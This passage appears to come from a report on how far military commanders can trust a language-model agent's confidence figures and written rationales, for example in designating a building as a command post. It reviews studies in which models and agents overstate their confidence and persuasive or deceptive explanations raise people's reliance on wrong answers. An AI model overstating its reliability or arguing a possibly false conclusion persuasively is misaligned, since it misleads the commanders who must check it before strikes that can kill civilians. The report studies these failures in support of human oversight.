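A model's confidence figures can also rank its answers fairly well while being far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 usable problems, its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its ratings ranked the problems with an AUROC of 0.714, and the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more included four of the nine successes. A mathematician short of time would do well to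 start with those 17, but shouldn't expect most of them to be solved. Nine successes are too few to establish firmly how well the model ranks problems.

### Where the figure comes from

Software can calculate confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer:

p(answer) = Π_t p(token t | question and earlier tokens)

Xiong and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this method with the sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally from the last. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, that once a reasoning trace has named an answer, the probability of that answer's token is biased. If the command-post agent had generated several pages of reasoning that ended in "command post", it would probably assign those words a high probability even if the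 evidence were weak.

A second method is to run the model several times and count how many answers agree. Xiong and colleagues tried this with five answers per question from GPT-3.5. On school maths, using agreement instead of the model's stated confidence raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.93. On professional law questions, it rose only from 0.52 to 0.66. This method also takes several times as much computing and, like a cross-check between different models, can't expose an error that every run shares.

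Asking a model to write down its confidence is the easiest method and works with any model. Xiong and colleagues found that the figures were mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%, much like those people give. The models they tested are now old, and Michael and colleagues later found written figures slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama. But *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy that is almost unrelated to the signal behind the confidence they write. The commander's 85% could therefore be wrong even if the agent's internal activity contained a better estimate.

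### Results for newer models and agents

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average stated confidence was 88%, and 79% of the answers were right. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. To vary only the difficulty, the researchers had models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was close enough:

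| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Confidence rose as the task became easier, but by much less than it should have. Models trained to reason at length did better, with a correlation of 0.94 between their stated confidence and the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for ordinary chat models.

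ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a random guesser who always states 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and one of Google's more recent models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, came last with 0.367.

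An armed force can't assume that a new model is well calibrated, and the developer may not publish any measure of its calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

The results for agents are worse. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested agents that search the web and found that the best model was right only 53% of the time when it stated 90–94% confidence. Its confidence figures were still somewhat useful for ranking its answers, since accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70%.

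The tools an agent uses may explain part of this. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made agents more overconfident, while running code made them less so. Search returns noisy text that can seem to support an answer, but code returns a definite result. An agent that searches intelligence reports is closer to one that searches the web than to one that runs code. However, *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, notes that other researchers found better calibration with search on general questions.

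Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. If a contractor replaced one model with another and kept the same interface, what an operator had learned about how far to trust "98%" would no longer apply.

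### Why training makes models overconfident

Models are often fairly well calibrated before developers train them on human preferences. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 14–20% after this training. Further training aimed at calibration reduced it to 2–7%. Overconfidence therefore comes partly from how developers train models in the later stages, and they can reduce it. One likely cause is that people prefer assured answers. Another, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take from earlier work, is that most benchmarks score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, which rewards guessing.

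They also cite evidence that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. This is a reason not to have the command-post agent rate its own designation in the same session. Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration when they told agents to look for faults in the work. Neither result comes from military tasks, but an army could easily test both ideas.

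### Confidence over a chain of steps

Errors accumulate when an answer depends on several steps. If an agent takes ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time for the whole chain to be right 95% of the time. A screen that showed only the last step's confidence would badly overstate how reliable the result is.

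The steps in a real task are rarely independent. If one misread grid reference would make all ten steps wrong, the chance that all ten are right could be as high as 95%. An agent may also correct an early mistake, or make one that doesn't affect the conclusion.

In Sánchez's main experiment, six agents searched a folder of invented financial documents that also contained irrelevant material. They were right 92–100% of the time on questions that needed two linked look-ups, but only 38–71% of the time on questions that needed five. Accuracy fell more steeply than it would with a constant error rate per step, perhaps because the longer questions were harder in other ways. Only seven questions needed five look-ups, and Sánchez reports that some of his conclusions depend on how the software graded answers. He also writes that the agents stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

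### What is 85% likely?

Even a perfectly calibrated figure doesn't help a commander who doesn't know which claim it describes. "Confidence: 85%" could be the probability that the building is a command post now, or that it was one when the last image was taken. It could refer only to how closely the transmissions match those of a battalion headquarters. A hurried reader might even take it as the probability that a strike would be justified.

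A confidence figure can vary widely depending on which claim it covers. Suppose there is an 85% chance that the building is a command post and an 80% chance that no civilians are using it. The chance that both are true is 68% if the two are independent, but could be anywhere from 65% to 80% if they are related. The software could make clear what each figure covers by attaching it to a complete sentence, such as "There is an 85% chance that this building housed a battalion headquarters at 0200 today".

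Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires US intelligence analysts to distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that judgment. Analysts express likelihood in standard terms, such as "very likely" for 80–95%. Their confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and their knowledge of the subject. To keep readers from confusing the two, the directive forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence.

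The command-post screen shows a number that looks like a probability but labels it "confidence". Two buildings could each have an 85% chance of being a headquarters, one based on three independent sources and the other on a partial intercept that is two days old. Analysts might have high confidence in the first judgment and low confidence in the second. The difference matters to a commander who has time for one more drone pass, because new evidence is more likely to change the second judgment. The directive also expects analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty and which developments would alter it, which would help the drone's crew know what to look for.

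A language model can give a likelihood and a confidence level in the required format, but the format doesn't make either reliable. Testers can check the likelihoods against outcomes. A statement that the evidence is strong is harder to score, so someone has to compare it with the sources.

### What readers make of it

Many answers come without a confidence figure, and readers then judge the model's confidence from its prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024, later published in Nature Machine Intelligence) tested how well they do this. Participants saw questions with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.75–0.78 on the AUROC scale. Participants who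 read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59–0.60, and on the multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", which suggests that they understood such cues. They were more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median length of 115 words and the short ones 34. These results suggest that three more sentences about antenna masts could make a commander more confident in the designation without giving any better reason for that confidence.

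When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates of how likely the model was to be right became better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Most lacked specialist knowledge, so they often couldn't supply the right answer even when they suspected the model was wrong.

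Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found a similar limit with a system that was not a language model. It used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and its confidence figures were well calibrated. In the main experiment, 72 online workers made their own prediction and then chose between it and the system's. Workers who saw the confidence figures chose the system's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, as they should have, but their final decisions were no more accurate than those of workers who didn't.

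Zhang and colleagues think this was because the cases that were hard for the system were also hard for people. Participants could tell from a low confidence figure that they should not rely on the system, but their own guesses were no better. A commander may also be able to order a drone pass, ask an analyst or wait. A low figure is most useful to an operator who has one of these options and time to use it.

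### Why war can break calibration

Calibration describes a model's performance on a particular set of cases, so a model can become poorly calibrated without changing. Suppose an agent designates 100 buildings as headquarters in pre-war tests, each with 85% confidence, and is right about 85 of them. The enemy then equips 30 empty buildings with masts and transmitters, and the agent can't distinguish them from real headquarters. It now designates 130 buildings with 85% confidence, but only about 65% of the designations are right.

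Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns commanders that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and that data about war is scarce. Deception and the placement of sensors can also skew the available data. CSET also warns that no system can remove all the uncertainty from some questions, such as what the enemy will do next.

Experiments on civilian questions support the first warning. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that on much harder biomedical questions, the AUROC of models' confidence fell to about 0.5, meaning that confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance. Operators therefore can't count on high-confidence answers being more likely to be right than low-confidence ones once conditions change. Agreement between repeated answers may be more reliable.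 *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested models in languages they had not been calibrated on. A method based on agreement had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But a change of language is a milder test than an enemy trying to deceive the system.

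Statistical corrections also depend on having relevant cases. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a technique that produces a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. The standard version becomes unreliable when the subject changes. The paper's version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new question. This helped on academic questions, but an army that meets a new kind of decoy has no such cases at first.

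A unit could record each designation, its confidence figure and what the building turned out to be. CSET recommends regular certification of units that use these systems, which would give someone a reason to keep this record. The record would take time to become useful, because with 100 checked designations at 85% confidence, chance alone could move the observed accuracy about seven percentage points either way. It would also be skewed, because staff learn more about buildings their forces strike or enter than about those a commander leaves alone.

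Feedback of this kind can also improve an agent's confidence estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent's confidence on whether its attempts at text games and simulated shopping eventually succeeded. The AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. The software could determine whether each attempt at those tasks had succeeded, but it may be impossible to determine whether a building was correctly designated as a target.

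## Do explanations help people catch wrong recommendations?

In many studies of civilians, mostly paid online workers, researchers have usually found that explanations lead people to accept more recommendations, and much less often that they help people pick out the wrong ones. This matters for commanders because the truth about a building may never come out, so they have to catch a wrong designation from what is on the screen. They might do so by reading the agent's reasons and noticing that the argument for a command post is weak.

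### Why early studies made explanations look helpful

Several early studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so they would have done best by accepting every recommendation. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if they ignored what the explanations said.

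Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems about as accurate as the participants. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants who had its help saw a recommendation and a confidence figure, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted phrases. For the logic questions, one of the researchers prepared arguments of at most two sentences, using the same tone for wrong options as for right ones. These arguments are closer to a language model's rationale than the explanations in the other two tasks.

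People scored 89% on the beer reviews when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence figure, better than either they or the AI did separately. They scored 88% when they also saw highlighted phrases. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

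The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help, and so learned to rely on it less.

### A test with reasoning traces and rationales

Palod and colleagues ran a similar test with language-model explanations in 2026. They gave high school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from India's hardest engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problem, which is roughly the position of a commander who can't open the sources.

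Each participant saw only one of five displays, with 25 people assigned to each:

- the answer alone
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace by another model
- the answer and a one-sided rationale, which another model generated when told to explain why the answer was correct
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against it

The share of wrong answers that people accepted, F, follows from two figures in the paper: overall accuracy, A, and the share of correct answers that people accepted, H. Because half the answers were wrong,

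A = ½ [H + (1 − F)], so F = 1 + H − 2A

With the answer alone, for example, F = 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533.

| Display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| One-sided rationale | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

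Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. These figures don't support so strong a claim. People were equally accurate with the trace and the two-sided explanation. Those who saw the trace accepted many more correct answers than those who saw the answer alone, and about as many wrong ones. Their ability to tell right from wrong answers (d′) was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the two-sided explanation and 0.2 for the answer alone. Unlike the two-sided explanation, the trace also made people more willing to accept any answer. A separate table in the paper gives slightly different acceptance rates for wrong answers, 54.2% for the answer alone and 54.0% for the trace, so the small increase in the table above may not exist.

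The sample is also too small to settle much. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, so chance alone could shift the gap between two displays by about 14 percentage points either way, which is more than the six-point gap between the answer alone and the two-sided explanation. To detect a real six-point gap reliably, the researchers would have needed about 1,100 judgments of wrong answers for each display, or about 270 people instead of 25. Even this calculation is optimistic because it treats every judgment as independent, although each person judged four wrong answers and two of those were the same for everyone.

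Acceptance of correct answers rose from 61% to 76% with the trace. This is the best-supported change, but it only just exceeds what chance could produce. The study is a good reason to test two-sided explanations on more people, but it doesn't establish that they work.

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided rationale, even though a different model had written it after the answer was produced, and 56.5% of the time for the actual trace. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were right. When they didn't, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgments were right. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning.

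### Arguments for and against

A two-sided explanation would show a commander the case for a telephone exchange beside the case for a command post. Bansal and colleagues tested an earlier form of this idea with two displays. One always explained the AI's two most likely answers, and the other did so only when the AI's confidence was low. The second display made people agree less often with low-confidence recommendations, but their final decisions were no more accurate. As with low confidence figures, people may have doubted the AI without having a better answer of their own. Doubt is more useful to a commander who only has to approve or reject a target, because rejecting a wrong target is already the right decision.

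Arguments against an answer can also be empty. In one of Palod's examples, R1 had solved a calculus problem correctly. The case against its answer listed slips that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without showing that R1 had made any. An agent instructed to argue against its own designations might write beside every one that the masts could belong to someone else, and commanders would soon stop reading the objection.

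Two-sided explanations may also lead people to reject more correct recommendations. If Palod's rates held for 80 correct and 20 wrong recommendations, people with two-sided explanations would accept about nine wrong ones, compared with 11 for people with traces, but they would reject about 26 correct ones instead of 19. Two-sided explanations would then be better only if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about four times as bad as rejecting a correct one. That may well be true for a strike on a building, but it probably isn't for a routine fuel request.

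### Persuasive prose

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more forceful wording makes a one-sided rationale more dangerous. The lead author works at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the 320 participants were civilians recruited online. Participants predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount, aided by GPT-4o predictions that were right about 67–76% of the time. Some saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

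Explanations made no measurable difference to accuracy, whatever their style, but they did raise reliance, most clearly when the style was neutral. Reliance tapered off with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. So ordinary explanations, without manipulative language, can be enough to make people follow a model more often.

Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Participants also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

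In an experiment with people doing real work, written reasons similarly increased reliance on an AI instead of strengthening people's own judgment. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports on 228 people who made 3,002 decisions while screening entries to an innovation challenge. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw recommendations with written reasons. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were community volunteers without that expertise, and the 48 entries came from a 2024 MIT Solve competition on health equity.

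They also found signs that the reasons may lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas. That would worry a headquarters that used an agent to screen battle plans, since its staff might reject a plan like Grant's at Vicksburg. But it is hard to say which recommendations were wrong in this experiment, because a health project may turn out years later to be better or worse than it looked on paper.

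A larger body of research measures whether language models can change people's opinions. Marusich and colleagues review some of it. A 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel found that language models can be as persuasive as people, and Salvi and colleagues found GPT-4 more persuasive than human opponents in conversation. Tailoring a message to the individual doesn't always make it more persuasive, as Hackenburg and Margetts found in 2024 for single political messages.

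These results don't carry over directly to military advice. In an opinion study, a model succeeds if it moves people towards the view it argues for, and there may be no correct view. A recommendation about a building is right or wrong, so moving the commander towards it helps only if it is right. People are also often reluctant to give up settled political views, while a commander may have no opinion about a building until the agent designates it. It is unclear whether this makes the commander easier to sway.

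In a study of misinformation, Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about whether statements were true or false more often than honest explanations did. Developers of a decision-support system would not normally tell a model to deceive, but they might tell it to justify a designation it has already made, as Palod and colleagues did for the one-sided rationale. They would then be asking for the best case for a conclusion that may be false.

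### Verification cost

Explanations do sometimes help. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against what they gain by catching an error. A simple formula captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation and C is the verification cost. Suppose a fuel estimate has a 20% chance of being wrong, a wrong one would cost a supply officer 60 minutes to put right, and a check would catch half the errors. The expected saving is 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes. If the officer has to read two documents for ten minutes, it makes sense to accept the estimate unread. If the explanation opens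 the relevant lines and cuts the check to two minutes, it makes sense to look.

Experiments suggest that people respond to the parts of this sum, though they don't do it in their heads. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 online participants find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, not a language model, suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers wrote its explanations in advance. In some conditions the software highlighted the AI's path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

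Highlighting the path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but not in the small or medium-sized ones. People could solve a small maze themselves almost as quickly as they could check the highlighted path, so the explanation saved them little time. When the software gave the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation. Raising the reward for each correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, which suggests that people check more when mistakes cost them more.

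In one version, the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, so the true rate of accepting wrong suggestions may not be zero, but people are good at rejecting a recommendation when the display shows them what is wrong with it.

Every wrong suggestion in the mazes came with a visibly broken path, an advantage that few other tasks share. A language model can support a wrong answer with true statements in a sensible order. In the formula, q was close to 1 for the mazes and may be close to 0 for a well-written rationale. This difference matters most when lives are at stake. L is then so large that almost any useful check is worth making, so the value of reading the explanation depends on whether it could reveal the error at all.

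In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In the five cases where it did, people with the AI's help outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people. Explanations did not clearly produce that result in any of the other 24. In three of those, people with the AI's help did outperform both, but they also did so when shown only recommendations and confidence figures.

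This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and knowing that an explanation helped makes it easy to decide that it allowed verification. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers varied how much effort verification took and measured the effect.

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful as long as it lets people confirm the answer. A faithful list of the factors behind a prediction often doesn't let them do that. The prediction may be right even if the factors look wrong, so people have to work out the answer themselves.

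### How far this account explains the results

Much of the evidence fits the idea that explanations help only when they make a recommendation easier to check. Highlighted phrases in a review don't show whether it is positive overall, because the rest of the review may point the other way. Assessing an argument for one answer to a logic question takes about as much effort as answering the question. Even a well-written GPT-4o explanation based on a student's family background and study habits can't confirm that the student passed. Explanations did not make people more accurate overall in any of these cases.

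Sources affect reliance differently from explanations because people can look at them. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied language-model answers to general-knowledge questions. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. The researchers note that junk sources or broken links presumably wouldn't help. A serial number that the commander can't look up presumably wouldn't help either.

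Kim and colleagues found that inconsistencies within an explanation also made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers. People can easily notice a contradiction without outside evidence. Operators shouldn't count on finding one, though, because a model with more consistent explanations may still give wrong answers just as often.

Two results fit the account less well. Palod's participants could do little to verify the answers, yet their judgments seemed to improve with the trace and with the two-sided explanation. The improvement may be chance, or participants may have been able to check a line of algebra without being able to solve the whole problem. The account also doesn't explain why reasons that people can't check so often increase acceptance. If people ignored these reasons, acceptance would stay the same, as it did with the written directions in the mazes. Rationales may persuade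 people because they sound like an expert making a case, which a list of directions doesn't.

### Which military tasks allow cheap checking

Neither Vasconcelos and colleagues nor Fok and Weld discuss military tasks, but their argument suggests that an explanation is likely to help with tasks where the operator can use it to check the recommendation much faster than by redoing the work.

Planning a supply route is a lot like solving a maze. If the agent draws the route on a map and shows each bridge's load limit beside the weight of the heaviest vehicle, a logistics officer can find an overloaded bridge in a minute or two. An officer can also check a timetable for aircraft that share airspace without redoing it, by looking for two aircraft in the same place at the same time. Answers about what an order says are similarly easy to check if they show the right paragraph of the order.

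These checks can show that a plan would work but not that it is the best one. Fok and Weld give the example of finding the nearest of three exits in a maze. They expect that drawing only the path to the recommended exit would help little, while drawing the shortest path to each exit would help a lot. Similarly, an agent that recommends one of three courses of action would have to show the distances, times and fuel for all three so that a staff officer could compare them. Nobody could check the expected losses in the same way, because they are forecasts.

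It is less clear whether explanations help people catch mistakes in identifying equipment in an image. If the display shows the relevant part of the picture, a trained analyst may confirm at a glance that a vehicle has an antenna mast, but a good decoy would pass the same check.

Some parts of the command-post designation are easier to check than others. If the rationale links to three dated images, staff can quickly confirm that vehicles parked in the courtyard on three nights. They cannot look up whether the vehicles and transmissions indicate a headquarters or a relay station. That inference takes expertise, and an officer with that expertise may need as long to assess the agent's argument as to examine the evidence independently.

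The claim about civilians is even harder to confirm, because no number of photographs of an empty courtyard could prove it, although a single photograph of children there would disprove it. The software could still help by listing the hours the images cover.

Predictions about what people will do are the hardest to check. If an agent predicts that an enemy battalion will withdraw tomorrow, the battalion may stay even if the agent's reasons are true. Fok and Weld point out that such outcomes depend partly on things neither the person nor the AI can observe. An operator can check the facts behind the prediction but has to wait to see whether the battalion withdraws.

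For some tasks, software could mark the errors, as it did in the maze. A conventional program can compare every vehicle's weight with every bridge's limit and show the failures in red, without relying on anything the language model wrote. This works because the limits are known, as the locations of the walls were in the maze. An army has no such record of which buildings are headquarters, so a program can flag a missing source or an old image, but not a building wrongly designated as a headquarters.

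## What have experiments with military personnel found?

Most of the evidence on whether explanations help people catch wrong recommendations comes from civilians. Officers may respond differently because they have relevant training and may have to answer for a strike. Many legal and ethical scholars expect officers to approve whatever a machine recommends. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) criticises this expectation that human judgment will become "little more than a rubber stamp". He argues that scholars often repeat it without evidence and overlook algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated output even when it is the better guide. Experiments on soldiers, cadets and intelligence analysts have found little rubber-stamping, but they mostly tested displays that had little in common with a language model's written rationale.

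### Approving a strike

Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested the expectation in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. They recreated the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's page about the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants were to assess intelligence about targets in simulated scenarios, with the intelligence attributed to either an AI or human analysts.

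Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Neither his summary nor the abstract gives the size of the difference, so its practical importance is unclear.

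The comparison tests whether people defer to a machine more than to a person, but it can't rule out that they defer too much to both. Suppose officers approve 95% of strikes when the information comes from analysts and 85% when it comes from the system. They would be showing a preference for the analysts while still approving most of what the system recommended, including many of its mistakes.

A lower approval rate may also be justified. Officers should be warier of a system than of analysts if the system is wrong more often, and they may reasonably want an accountable person behind the information when civilians could die. The result shows algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the system was at least as reliable as the analysts, which is hard to establish for a hypothetical strike.

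### Following wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, a task with right answers. The cadets had to use the wings and tail of pictured aircraft to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice questions with feedback, they answered ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each picture and some features obscured. In most cases they then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

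The advice consisted of an identification and a sentence saying that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still undergoing it. The researchers varied this description, whether the adviser was human, and whether the advice was right. No participant received an explanation for the advice.

For the main results, they used the five easier questions, where participants could check the advice against the picture:

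| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the second row seem low partly because they are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the chance of following it, which was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice on either measure.

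One possible reason is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, close to what guessing would produce, so the public had more reason to take advice. The difference between the groups' responses to advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but the groups answered three years apart and mostly lived in different countries. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may have helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

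They treat the third row of the table as evidence of algorithm aversion, which would mean that cadets ignored good advice as often as the public did. This is doubtful because they counted someone as following advice only if that person switched to the AI's answer. A cadet who was right from the start, and whom the AI agreed with, had no reason to switch. The paper describes keeping only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials suggests otherwise. Each cadet answered five easier questions, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so the expected total is

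236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

This is very close to the 516 trials in the table, so the table probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, many of the 229 trials counted as rejections would be cases of a cadet keeping a correct answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases from their measure of reliance for this reason. The study is fairly good evidence that cadets rarely abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, but weak evidence that they were averse to algorithms.

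Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when testing was described as still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human made almost no difference to cadets. It is sensible to pay attention to testing, and official policies call for this kind of knowledge about a system's general limits. But the researchers made the advice wrong equally often under both descriptions, so knowing about the testing couldn't help cadets work out which advice to reject.

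### Ignoring the machine

Trainee officers in Australia seem to have paid little attention to a machine's output even when it could have helped them. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe experiments from 2024 with 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remotely controlled weapon and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger appeared carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. The trainee could shoot by clicking the mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

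Some clips had boxes and object labels like those of computer-vision software. The labels, which were correct in some clips and wrong in others, had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision.

What the stranger carried made a large difference. In one series of clips, the stranger held either a rifle or a camera, and trainees did much worse with the camera. The paper gives its results as statistical estimates. If these come from an ordinary logistic model, the chance of a right decision in the clearer footage was

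p = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.84 + 1.72)) ≈ 0.93 with a rifle

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.84 − 1.72)) ≈ 0.29 with a camera

Trainees would then have shot about seven in ten of the people holding cameras. Correct labels could have prevented some of these mistakes, but there is no sign that they did. However, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Given the margin of error in the results for these clips, correct labels might have raised the odds of a right decision by as much as 50%.

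Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. The researchers also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves. A commander reading about radio transmissions has nothing comparable to look at, and may depend on the agent's account much more than a gunner depends on a label. The labels also only named objects, without recommending shooting or giving a reason for it.

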